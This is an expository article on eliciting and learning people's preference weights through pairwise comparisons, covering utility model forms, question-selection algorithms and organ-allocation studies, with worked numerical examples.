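If all the questions use profiles above the threshold, the answers fit a linear function perfectly, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the system must then choose between (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4). The linear function gives them scores of 0.27 and 0.40, so the system picks the second. But the person gets no value from objective 2 in either case, so their utilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and they prefer the first.

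Compromising on equal weights still gives the wrong choice here, and it also leads to wrong choices above the threshold. There, the person prefers (0.4, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.6), with utilities of 1.0 and 0.9, but equal weights rank the second option higher. No weights fit both preferences, because the earlier one requires a weight above 0.6 on objective 1 and this one requires a weight below 0.4. The designer could detect the problem from this contradiction only if the questions covered both sides of the threshold, and even then a method that allows for errors might treat it as noise.

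Some people use thresholds. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about which of two patients should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a second child added nothing. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

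Many of the participants nevertheless said that adding up weighted features best described how they decided, although they couldn't give exact weights. The sample was small, and two of the three comparisons came from an earlier study in which people often changed their answers to them. The questions also compared individual patients, and someone who ignores a second child in such a comparison may still value the years of life a whole system gains in proportion to how many there are. In the heart study, which asked about system outcomes, language models that read participants' explanations predicted their answers no better than linear weights did.

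### Additive functions and independence

An additive function replaces each weight with a curve:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The curves can bend or jump, so this form can represent the threshold in the example exactly. It needs more data than a linear function because it has more values to estimate. With six objectives of ten levels each, the curves have 54 steps, while a linear function has six weights. Fifty-four is still far fewer than the million scores in a table of every combination. A curve is unreliable at levels that appeared in few questions, and its values beyond the tested range are guesses.

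*Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a decision analysis textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, explains when a sum is justified. For outcomes that are certain, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that how a person trades some objectives against each other does not depend on the levels of the others. If this condition and some technical ones hold, and there are at least three objectives, an additive function can reproduce all of the person's choices.

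Two participants interviewed by Keswani and colleagues broke this condition by counting child dependents only when the patient or the children were young. Suppose patient A has a child and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B has no children and would gain 14. Someone with this view might choose A if both patients are 35 and B if both are 70. In an additive function, age contributes the same amount to both patients' scores, so it cancels out. The function therefore favours the same patient at both ages, so it gets one of the two choices wrong whatever the shape of the curves.

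When outcomes are uncertain, an additive function requires a stronger condition, called additive independence. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of the best level on both of two objectives or the worst level on both. A second gamble always gives the best level on one objective and the worst on the other, with an even chance of which is which. Each objective has the same chance of reaching its best level in both gambles, so every additive function gives them the same expected utility. A person who wants to avoid failing on both objectives will prefer the second gamble, and no additive function can represent that preference.

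The first condition can hold when the second fails. For example, the person described earlier has a utility equal to the cube of a linear score, so their choices between guaranteed outcomes look linear. If they weigh two objectives equally and both run from 0 to 1, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for them and the second has 0.125.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) derives the additive form from a condition on noisy choices. Roughly, the probability that a person prefers a profile with two changes over the original must be determined by the probabilities for each change alone. Under Bradley-Terry, if each of two improvements is preferred to the original 73% of the time, each adds 1 to utility, so the two together should be preferred 88% of the time. If they were preferred only 75% of the time, the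 improvements would partly substitute for each other, and an additive function would overrate the combination.

### How much simplifying rules matter for prediction

Cousins and colleagues built a model that learns a curve for each attribute and allows the curves to depend on one other attribute. They fitted it separately to each of 55 people who had compared kidney patients in two earlier studies, then tested it on held-out answers. It predicted 90% correctly in both studies, while a linear model with logistic noise predicted 90% and 89%. A standard additive model with smooth curves did worse, at 87% and 84%, which suggests that extra flexibility can reduce accuracy when each person answers a limited number of questions.

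The advantage was clearer for five simulated decision-makers that Cousins and colleagues programmed with thresholds and similar rules. Their model predicted 89% of these answers, and the linear model predicted 85%. For one real participant, their model gave a first dependent much more weight than a second, but it predicted only 78% of answers, compared with 76% for the linear model. Thresholds like this one seem to change few answers to the kinds of questions people had already faced, but they could matter a great deal for a new set of options that mostly lie on one side of the threshold.

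People sometimes describe rules that no utility function can reproduce. One participant interviewed by Keswani and colleagues compared years of life gained first, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 16 and has one, and C would gain 12 and has two. B then beats A and C beats B because of their dependents, but A beats C because A gains eight more years. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) explains that a utility function can represent strict preferences only if they are consistent, which rules out such cycles. A more flexible utility function doesn't help, because the rule compares two patients directly instead of scoring each one separately.

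### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It lets a designer learn a utility function without choosing a formula for it. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists the ability to go beyond linear utility as its first reason for using one. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes a version that Chu and Ghahramani proposed in 2005. In this version, answers follow Thurstone's model, but an unknown function of the attributes replaces the separate scores.

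The assumption about new profiles is in the kernel, a formula for how strongly the utilities of two profiles vary together. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses the common choice

k(x, y) = s² · e^−(‖x − y‖² / 2ℓ²)

where s sets the typical size of the variation in utility and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the connection between profiles fades with distance. A small ℓ allows a wiggly function and a large ℓ produces a smooth one. Other kernels give the earlier forms. One based on the dot product of the two profiles makes utility linear, and a sum of separate kernels for each objective makes it additive.

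Suppose s = 1, ℓ = 0.2, the average utility before any answers is 0, and the answers show that profile (0.5, 0.5) has a utility of 1. The predicted utility of a profile 0.1 away is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 0.2, the prediction falls to 0.61 and the standard deviation rises to 0.80. At (0.9, 0.9), which is 0.57 away, the prediction is 0.02 and the standard deviation is almost back to 1, its value before any answers.

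An optimiser that used only the predicted scores would therefore choose (0.5, 0.5) over (0.9, 0.9), although the second is better on both objectives. This kernel doesn't include the assumption that more is better. The large standard deviation at least shows that the score is a guess, so a system could ask about the new profile.

Gaussian processes need a lot of data because they are so flexible. Spacing profiles 0.2 apart from 0 to 1 on each objective takes six profiles for one objective, 36 for two and 46,656 for six. A larger length scale reduces the number, but only by assuming that distant profiles have similar utilities. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) notes that analysts often treat the choice of kernel and its settings as model selection. They can check that choice against the profiles people have compared, but not against profiles unlike those.

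### Neural networks

A neural network computes utility through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. It can represent thresholds and interactions without a designer specifying them, and it can score text directly, which is why reward models take this form. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) notes that labellers compare only a small share of the possible pairs of prompts and replies, and proves a convergence rate for Bradley-Terry models with deep networks that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. This gives the method a theoretical basis, but more comparisons of familiar kinds of text may not improve the scores of unfamiliar kinds.

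In the tests by Cousins and colleagues on the kidney data, this flexibility made predictions of real people's answers slightly less accurate. A simple neural network predicted 89% and 86% of the answers correctly in the two studies, both below the linear model. On the simulated decision-makers, it did slightly better than the linear model, with 87% against 85%.

A common type of network is piecewise linear, so its score continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. If a person's utility levels off at 0.7 on some objective, but the questions covered only values up to 0.6, the network may keep adding utility up to 1. The prediction of a Gaussian process with the kernel above would return to the average, with high uncertainty, whereas an ordinary network outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that a learned reward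 represents whatever aspects the raters used to judge the examples they saw.

A designer can also combine a flexible form with a simple one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn a separate function for each value, measuring how well behaviour serves it, then combine these functions with linear weights. In their simulation of drivers choosing routes, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route were always the cheapest, we couldn't tell from a driver's choices whether they cared about time or money.

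### Attributes left out of the profile

Correlation causes a different problem when the profile leaves out something people care about. Zilberstein and colleagues explain that the farther a donor heart travels, the greater the risk of graft failure, because a heart tolerates less than four hours without blood supply. Suppose a person cares about years of life, x₁, and the condition of the heart on arrival, z, but not about distance itself:

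u = x₁ + 0.5z

The profiles show years of life, x₁, and nearness, x₂, which is higher when the distance is shorter. If the person assumes that z equals x₂, their answers fit x₁ + 0.5x₂ perfectly. Then a new preservation method raises z to 0.9 at any distance, and the system must choose between (0.7, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6). The learned function gives them scores of 0.80 and 0.90, so the system picks the second, but the person's utilities are 1.15 and 1.05, so the person prefers the first. Testing the function on more questions from before the change would not have revealed the problem.

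A person might instead assume that everything not shown is the same for both options. The weights on the objectives shown can then be accurate, but the function gives the same score to two policies that differ only in something it leaves out. For example, a policy that refused all patients over 60 might have the same six numbers as one that didn't. The function would score the two policies equally even if it were more flexible or learned from more questions about those six numbers.

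The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this matters. Four participants wanted more information about the patients in difficult cases and said it might change their decision. If people make different assumptions about the missing details at different times, their answers will look inconsistent even if their values are stable. Participants also had different reasons for counting time on the waiting list. Some saw it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and some thought it fair to prioritize those who had waited longest. A treatment that made dialysis much easier to bear would weaken the argument from suffering but not the one from fairness, so two people with the same learned weight on waiting time could come to disagree.

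Keswani and colleagues began each interview by asking which features should and should not count, before showing any profiles. Designers of other preference studies can do the same and add the features people mention to the profiles. But each added feature makes the comparisons harder to read and the function harder to learn, and people can name only the features they think of in advance.

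## Which comparisons to ask

When utility is linear, every answer cuts away part of the region of possible weights. To reuse the function on new options, a designer needs the remaining region to be small in every direction, including directions that don't affect today's choice. A region can have a small area and still be long in one direction. Suppose there are three objectives, so the possible weights form a triangle, and a person has answered many questions that trade objective 1 against objective 2 but none that involve objective 3. The answers leave a thin wedge with its point at corner 3, where all the weight is on objective 3. The wedge may cover only 2% of the triangle, yet the weight on objective 3 can still be anything from 0 to 1, so the function may misrank new policies that differ on that objective.

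A better measure is the region's diameter, the greatest distance between two weight vectors that both fit the answers. If the diameter is at most ε, every vector in the region is within ε of the true one, and the earlier bound on regret holds for any option set.

### The minimum number of questions

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes a number of questions of order d log(1/ε), whatever the method. Their proof counts answer sequences. Make a list of weight vectors so far apart that no estimate is within ε of two of them. If two vectors on the list led to the same answers, the method would return the same estimate for both, and would be off by more than ε for at least one. Every vector therefore needs its own sequence of answers. Q questions with three possible answers allow at most 3^Q sequences. Because the weights sum to 1, they vary in d − 1 dimensions,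 and the list can contain c(1/ε)^(d−1) vectors, where c does not depend on ε. So

3^Q ≥ c(1/ε)^(d−1)

Q ≥ (d − 1) log₃(1/ε) + log₃ c

With six objectives, no method can guarantee an estimate within ε = 0.05 of the true weights using fewer than 14 questions, however it chooses them. The possible weight vectors fill a five-dimensional region with a volume of 0.0204, and the vectors within 0.05 of any one estimate fill at most 0.00000164. A method therefore needs at least 12,400 different estimates to cover the region. The weight vectors that produce exact ties have no volume, so only the two strict answers to each question count. Q questions can then lead to at most 2^Q estimates, which first exceeds 12,400 at Q = 14. Halving ε raises the minimum by only about five questions.

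The number of questions stays near the minimum only if each one splits the remaining weights roughly evenly. If 90% of those weights predict the same answer, getting that answer rules out only the other 10%.

### Halving one dimension at a time

Ge and colleagues' algorithm takes the number of objectives, d, and the permitted error. It lays d − 1 perpendicular axes across the region of weights and works through them one at a time. With three objectives, one axis can measure w₁ and the other the difference between w₂ and w₃.

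On each axis, the algorithm finds the middle of the region and chooses two profiles that would be valued equally at that point. To cut at w₁ = 0.5, for example, it could compare (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) with (0.4, 0.7, 0.7). The first profile is 0.4 better on objective 1 and 0.4 worse on the other two, so a person who prefers it has a w₁ above 0.5. The algorithm keeps the half that fits the answer and repeats the step until the width is at most 2ε/√(d−1), then moves to the next axis.

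When it has finished every axis, the true weights lie in a box with sides of that length, and the algorithm returns the centre of the box. The farthest point in the box is half a diagonal away:

½ · √(d−1) · 2ε/√(d−1) = ε

For six objectives and ε = 0.05, each side can be at most 0.0447. Any two weight vectors are at most √2 ≈ 1.414 apart, and five halvings reduce this to 0.0442, so five axes take at most 25 questions. This count assumes that every answer is correct, that the system may ask about any pair of profiles, and that each cut falls exactly in the middle. The error here is measured on weights that sum to 1. Rescaling the weights to length 1 can make the error up to √6 times as large, and guaranteeing 0.05 on that scale takes seven halvings per axis, or 35 questions.

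The count exceeds the minimum of 14 partly because halving the width of a region doesn't halve its volume. In the triangle, the cut at w₁ = 0.5 splits the area into one quarter and three quarters.

Ge and colleagues handle possibly wrong answers by asking each question many times and following the majority. A nearly even vote means the weights lie close to the cut, so the algorithm can move on to the next axis. This isn't practical with a person, although they call it efficient. Under Bradley-Terry with weights that sum to 1, their formula requires about 790,000 repetitions of each question for ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence. If every utility gap were ten times as large, it would still require about 8,000.

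### Cutting through the centre

The cutting-plane method that Zilberstein and colleagues use has no fixed axes. It starts with the whole region of possible weights, a tolerance δ for errors in the answers, and a limit on the number of questions. At each step it finds the region's analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. Before the first answer, this centre is the vector of equal weights.

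The next question compares two profiles that the value function at the centre would rate equally. The algorithm rescales the centre to length 1, moves the same short distance from it in two opposite directions to get the profiles, and rescales both to length 1. It chooses the direction in which the product of distances falls most slowly, which is roughly the region's longest direction.

With two objectives, and profiles 0.3 apart as in the heart study, the first question compares (0.81, 0.59) with (0.59, 0.81) and cuts at w₁ = 0.5. If the person prefers the first profile and the tolerance is zero, the centre moves to w₁ = 0.79, and the next question cuts there. The centre is above the remaining range's midpoint of 0.75 because the boundary at w₁ = 0 still counts in the product and pushes the centre away.

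After each answer, the algorithm adds the new boundary and recalculates the centre. It stops when the diameter is at most ε or the questions run out. If no answer was off by more than δ, the estimate and the true weights both lie in the final region, so the error can't exceed the diameter. As with minimax regret, there is no advance limit on how many questions the method will need, and Zilberstein and colleagues report that it can stall when the target is strict.

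### Sieving a list of candidates

Iterative sieving was designed to find the best option on a finite list. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, study lists where each option is a subset of n items and its value is the sum of its items' unknown weights. Such a list can have up to 2ⁿ options, but they prove that about n² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to find the best one.

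In each round, the algorithm draws a random sample of the options and asks enough questions to sort it. It then uses the sorted order to remove every option it can prove is no better than the best one in the sample. Suppose the sample includes A (0.9, 0.2) and B (0.5, 0.5), and the person prefers A. For them, gaining 0.4 on objective 1 outweighs losing 0.3 on objective 2. Multiplying both numbers by 1.5 shows that gaining 0.6 outweighs losing 0.45, so A must also beat (0.3, 0.65), and the algorithm can remove that option without asking about it. The algorithm can also add together the differences between several pairs of options. Cohen-Addad and colleagues use the term "envelope" for the set of all differences obtained by this scaling and adding.

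The sample size depends on the list's conic dimension, k. This is the length of the longest sequence of options in which no option's comparison with the first one follows from the order of those before it. A sample of about 2k options from a list of N removes at least half the list on average. To see why, we can go through the list from best to worst and mark each option whose comparison with the best sampled option does not follow from the order of the sampled options before it. Each marked option has a 2k/N chance of being in the sample, but by the definition of k, the sample can contain at most k of them. The expected number of marked options is therefore at most k ÷ (2k/N), or N/2, and the algorithm can remove the rest.

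Zilberstein and colleagues use this to learn weights by sieving a fine net of profiles of length 1. As shown earlier, the best profile of length 1 is the weight vector itself, and the regret of any other is half its squared distance from that vector. An error of at most ε therefore requires a regret of at most ε²/2. The spacing of the net can account for half of this, because the nearest profile in the net may be ε/√2 from the true weights. The other half allows the algorithm to remove profiles whose differences are close to the envelope but outside it.

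When few enough profiles are left, the algorithm finds the best of them by direct comparison and returns it as the estimate. With error-free answers, the estimate is within ε of the true weights, and the expected number of questions is at most of order

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

This limit is known in advance, but it grows roughly with the square of the minimum. With six objectives and ε = 0.05, the net contains millions of profiles. With the heart study's settings, each round samples about 18 of them, and sorting those takes over 50 questions. If each round removed only half the net, going from two million profiles to 18 would take about 17 rounds and 900 questions.

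Drawing conclusions from several answers can also magnify their errors. In the example, multiplying the comparison of A and B by 1.5 multiplies any error in it by 1.5 too. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore limit the sum of the multipliers, to 4 in their study, although this removes fewer profiles per round.

### Combining cuts and sieving

The hybrid algorithm of Zilberstein and colleagues begins with up to 30 cuts through the analytic centre. If these make the region small enough, it stops and returns the centre. Otherwise it lays out the net and takes the profile closest in direction to the centre as its current favourite. It removes every profile that can't beat the favourite under any of the remaining weights. Then it sieves the remaining profiles, combining the cuts with the order of each new sample to remove more.

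The extra removals are safe because the true weights are among those that remain, so a profile that loses under all the remaining weights must also lose under the true ones. The hybrid therefore keeps sieving's guarantee that the error is at most ε, and its expected number of questions is at most 30 more than the limit for sieving.

### How the methods compare in simulations

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people with six objectives and linear utility. For each target accuracy, they drew 20 random weight vectors and allowed up to 250 questions. Sieving needed over 100 questions for strict targets. This is far fewer than 900, so its rounds must usually have removed much more than half the net. Cutting through the centre took up to about 50 questions. The hybrid needed fewer, almost exactly as many as halving one dimension at a time.

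250 random questions weren't enough to reach the target. As the region shrinks, a random cut becomes more likely to miss it. With two objectives and a remaining range of 0.05, a cut at a random weight between 0 and 1 hits the range once in 20 questions on average, while a well-chosen question halves the range every time.

In a second test, they set the target error at 0.05 and added a random amount between −δ and δ to one of the two utilities before each answer. Halving lost the most accuracy as δ grew, and the hybrid's error was 30% smaller than halving's. Even so, the hybrid's error approached 0.35 at δ = 0.1. With two objectives, an error of that size is the difference between weighting them equally and weighting them 68 to 32.

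Halving is fragile because it never returns to a half it has discarded. Suppose a person has w₁ = 0.7, and in the first question x is 0.2 better on objective 1 and 0.2 worse on objective 2. The difference in utility is only 0.08, so noise of up to 0.1 can reverse the answer. The algorithm then keeps the range from 0 to 0.5, and the estimate can get no closer to 0.7 than 0.5, even if every later answer is correct. The hybrid's tolerance keeps some weights on the side of each cut that the answer ruled out, which helps when the true weights are close to the cut.

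The comparison is somewhat unfair to halving. The tested version asks only as many questions as the algorithm for error-free answers, and a cap of 250 would have left room to ask each of its 35 questions seven times. Repeating them would have helped with simulated noise, which is independent each time, but probably less with a person, who may remember the earlier answer. The test also included only errors between options of similar utility. If someone misreads an easy question and answers it wrongly, the hybrid can lose the true weights too.

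### Choosing questions by expected information

Bayesian methods start with a probability for each weight vector. After each answer, they multiply each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. A wrong answer makes the true weights less likely but doesn't rule them out completely, so later answers can make them likely again.

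One way to choose the next question is to maximise the expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(answer) measures the system's uncertainty about what the person will say, and H(answer | w) measures how unsure a person with weights w would be of their own answer. The best questions are therefore easy for the person to answer, but with answers that are hard for the system to predict.

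Suppose half of the probability is on weights that favour x by a utility gap of 1, and half on weights that favour y by 1. Each answer has a predicted probability of 50%, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Under Bradley-Terry, a person with either set of weights chooses the option they favour 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.16 bits. Making all the differences between x and y five times as large raises the gain to 0.94 bits. Both questions divide the weights into the same two groups, so a method that assumes error-free answers would treat them as equivalent.

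*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compares this rule with volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had used in 2017 to teach robots people's preferences. Volume removal chooses the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability before rescaling. If the two options are identical, every weight vector gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves all the probabilities. This is the best possible result under volume removal, although the answer gives no information about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually returns some other question.

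Even then, the question can be hard to answer. With volume removal, a person teaching a robot how fast to reach for a plate might have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal. People also found these questions easier to answer, including in an experiment with a real robot.

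They also give a stopping rule. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the system stops when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Choosing one question at a time isn't always optimal, but they prove that if the questions come from a finite list, this method needs at most about three times as many questions to get 95% of the information from the best possible sequence.

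*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) applies the same rule to non-linear utility functions. Zilberstein and colleagues caution that results from Bayesian methods, including a 2022 method by Lin and colleagues, depend on the starting probabilities and the assumed pattern of errors. These methods generally estimate how uncertain the weights are rather than guarantee a maximum error.

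### Information and improvement are different targets

A system that needs to make only one recommendation can instead ask about the pair whose answer should most improve that recommendation, as Boroomand and Wright (2025) do in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*.

In the four-option example, this rule, like minimax regret, can favour a question other than the most informative one. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 3/7 and 1, and answers are free of error. The system would recommend A, with an expected utility of 0.7, over D, with 0.6. A question that splits the range at 5/7 gives a full bit of information, but it can't improve the recommendation, because A is still better if w is above 5/7, and A and D have the same expected utility if w is below it.

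Asking about A and D directly gives only 0.81 bits, because the system already expects the person to choose A with 75% probability. But in the other 25% of cases, switching to D raises expected utility from 0.55 to 0.60, so the expected improvement is 0.0125. Boroomand and Wright's rule would select this question, while maximizing information gain would select the cut at 5/7.

Earlier studies of exoskeletons, powered frames that move a wearer's legs, used people's preferences to find the best gait for each user. *ROIAL* (2020) instead aims to learn a user's "preference landscape", meaning how much they like each possible gait. Its algorithm combines comparisons with rough ratings and models utility with a Gaussian process over four gait parameters, which might describe the length or timing of a step, for example.

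Three users without disabilities tried it on an exoskeleton called Atalante. The landscapes showed where the users agreed and disagreed, which the earlier methods could not do. Three people are too few to show much about what people in general prefer. The extra questions could help if a change to the machine ruled out someone's favourite gait, because the landscape could be used to find a good alternative. A search that had concentrated on the favourite might have collected little information about other gaits.

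Learning about every gait would mean making people walk in ways they dislike, so the algorithm estimates a "region of avoidance" containing those gaits and is designed to avoid asking about them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a later account of the work, reports that in simulation the algorithm accurately estimated the region's boundary and the utilities outside it. The learned utilities are reusable only outside the region, so an optimiser should not rely on them for gaits inside it.

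### Hypothetical profiles

Researchers studying policies, unlike those studying gaits, can ask people to compare outcomes that nobody has to experience. These hypothetical comparisons can be much more informative. For example, comparisons among A, B and C cannot distinguish a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.95, but a single question can if it uses a hypothetical pair for which the preference switches at a weight of 5/7.

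Cohen-Addad and colleagues give an example from networks. A cut divides the points of a network into two groups, and its size is the number of links between the groups. In a network of three points, every cut has size 2 if all the points are linked and size 0 if none are. Comparing cuts produces only ties in both networks, so it can't distinguish them, although finding a smallest cut is trivial in both.

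Hypothetical profiles can be unrealistic. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that people may not be able to make sense of artificial questions, and reply that researchers have generated useful ones for tasks such as classifying text. Some profiles of length 1 are very odd. On the scales of the heart study, the profile (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) would mean 22 years of life gained per heart, but only 50% of untransplanted patients surviving a year and hearts travelling 1,000 miles on average. The cutting-plane method avoids such extremes by keeping its profiles close to the centre, but the sieving method draws its profiles from the whole net.

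Even a moderate-looking profile can be impossible. In a sample question from the heart study, one option has an overall transplant rate of 77.1%, or 3,857 transplants a year. Its rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match, is 26.0%, or 651 transplants. If both rates refer to the same waiting list, the list has about 5,000 people, about half of them disadvantaged, and the other 2,500 would have to receive about 3,200 transplants.

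This doesn't matter if people take each number at face value and their utility is linear. But someone who notices the problem may ignore one of the numbers or replace it with a more plausible one, and the algorithm would then cut the region in the wrong place.

Zilberstein and colleagues point out that sieving can also run on a list of medically meaningful profiles or the results of simulated policies. This would make the questions more realistic, but sieving would then be guaranteed only to find the best profile on that list, not to estimate the weights accurately.

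## Asking about outcomes: the heart transplant study

To find out how people think a country should share out donor organs, most earlier researchers described two patients and asked which of them should get the organ. In their heart study, Zilberstein and colleagues instead described the results of two policies, such as how many patients would die waiting, and asked which results were better.

### Choosing between patients

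In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets can tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's judgments to break the ties.

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people recruited online which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought or ought not to take into account. Age came first, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, but the instructions had given it as an example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 for and 5 against, and general health had 44 for and 9 against. The researchers then gave each of these three attributes two values: 30 or 70 years old; one alcoholic drink a month or five a day; and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.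 These values make eight possible patients, and 289 new participants compared all 28 pairs.

The young, healthy, light drinker won 94% of comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6%. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same top patient with skin cancer in remission a worth of 0.24, on a scale where the top patient has a worth of 1. Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean saving the top patient is four times as important, because the ratio reflects only how rarely people would pass over that patient. They also never asked people whether saving two patients of one kind is better than saving three of another, so they didn't let the weights reduce the number of transplants.

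In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the weights. With the weights, the top-ranked kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind, and most of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Weights in the same order but evenly spaced from 1 to 0.993 led to almost the same matches. Breaking ties therefore required little more than a ranking of patients, but setting a policy that helps some groups at the expense of others requires knowing how much each gain is worth.

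### Weights for a national score

The US rules for allocating adult hearts sort patients into 68 tiers based on medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, and rank patients within a tier by waiting time. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules, has been working on a replacement called continuous distribution, which gives each patient a single score, a weighted sum of their attributes. The US has allocated lungs this way since March 2023.

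To help set the weights, the network shows people two attributes and asks which is more important when prioritizing a patient, all else being equal. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, reports the results for hearts from 702 responses. "A highly medically urgent candidate" received 37.4% of the weight, a child 23.7% and a past organ donor 14.1%. A candidate with good post-transplant outcomes received about 6%, and a very nearby one about 3%.

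The heart study's participants put a weight of 0.37 on life years gained. This doesn't contradict the 6%, because the 0.37 is the value of a result for the whole system, while the 6% is the priority a patient should get for an attribute. The attribute questions also don't specify amounts, such as how near "very nearby" is or how much longer a patient with good outcomes would live, so the answers don't describe a definite trade-off.

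Officials themselves judge these weights by their results. Messick reports that the heart committee thought the weight on nearby candidates might have to be higher to make placing organs more efficient. The lung committee gave children a weight of 20% because an analysis showed that this would probably achieve the transplant rate it wanted, and that a higher weight would add little.

Lung allocation also shows how a low weight can lead to results that officials don't want. OPTN (2020) reports that participants in the lung exercise ranked placement efficiency last of six attributes. Donor lungs travelled farther in the first year of the new score than in the year before. The network's board later took emergency action to change the weights, and HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists shorter travel among the aims. The exercise was only one input to the original weights, so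 it may not have caused the longer travel. But officials couldn't have predicted the problem from the exercise, because it didn't measure how much extra travel people would accept.

Work on the heart score has stopped for a different reason. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the agency told the network to pause until it had dealt with organs going to patients out of the official order. In July 2025, the heart committee agreed to write to the board about its concerns, including patient safety (OPTN, 2025).

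Researchers have proposed other ways to rank heart patients. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a new urgency score based on laboratory tests and the devices supporting a patient. With this score, the first patient in line for a heart would have a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% now. One of the researchers concludes that the change could save more lives. That is plausible, but the result shows only who would come first, and the number of lives saved also depends on how long those patients live after a transplant and what happens to the patients they overtake.

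### Means and ends

In 2015, John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm distinguished between the ends people want from a kidney exchange and the means of reaching them. Zilberstein and colleagues, including Sandholm, apply this distinction to the questions people are asked. They argue that people should say what the system ought to achieve and a computer should work out which patient to choose.

A small example shows why this can matter. Suppose a heart of blood type O arrives today and one of type A arrives tomorrow. Patient P has type O, can accept only today's heart and would gain 8 years of life. Patient Q has type A, can accept either heart and would gain 10 years. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible, and who knows only about today's heart, would give it to Q. P can't accept tomorrow's heart, so the total gain is 10 years. Giving today's heart to P and tomorrow's to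 Q would gain 18 years. The person fell short of their own goal because the question also required a forecast, which a simulation can make better than they can.

Patient-level questions have advantages too. They are easier to picture than a comparison of six statistics about a national system, and they are quick to answer. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, people took seven minutes on average to read the instructions and make all 28 choices.

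Some people also care about how a system makes its decisions. Most of Freedman and colleagues' participants did not find race an acceptable reason to prioritize a patient. A function of the six totals can't reflect this objection, because it depends only on the totals and not on how a policy reaches them. The priority for past organ donors also seems meant to reward them for donating, which none of the heart study's objectives measures. A designer could add the transplant rate of past donors as a seventh objective, but adding objectives wouldn't express an objection to the use of race.

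US regulations also limit the grounds for decisions. Allocation may not depend on where a patient lives, except as far as other aims, including access to transplants, require it. One of the heart study's objectives is the transplant rate of patients from economically distressed communities. A policy could raise this rate by giving priority to patients at certain addresses, and people might welcome the higher rate but object to the method.

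A designer could use both kinds of question. They could first ask people which grounds are acceptable, as Freedman and colleagues did in their first survey, and exclude policies that use any others. They could then use comparisons of outcomes to help choose among the remaining policies.

### The questions and the people who answered them

Zilberstein and colleagues chose their six objectives with clinical experts. Life years gained is how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than on the waiting list, so a patient who would live 11 years with a transplant and 1 year without one gains 10. Biologically disadvantaged patients are those with blood type O or with antibodies that rule out more than half of donors.

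Each question was a table with a row for each objective and columns for option A, option B and the difference. Most cells also gave a yearly total. In a sample question, B gains 0.7 more years of life per heart than A, or 2,447 more years of life annually across the country. Participants could also explain their choice in writing.

Some of the totals look wrong. In the sample question, 53.5% of untransplanted patients survive a year under A and 67.4% under B, and the table lists 692 fewer deaths a year under B. That total seems to come from applying the rates to all of the roughly 5,000 patients on the list, including those who get a heart. With the transplant rates shown, about 1,145 patients go without a heart under A and 1,240 under B. If all the rates refer to the same list, there would be about 530 deaths under A and 400 under B, a difference of 130. Participants who relied on the death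 counts would have thought survival mattered about five times as much as it did, which may have raised its weight, the second highest.

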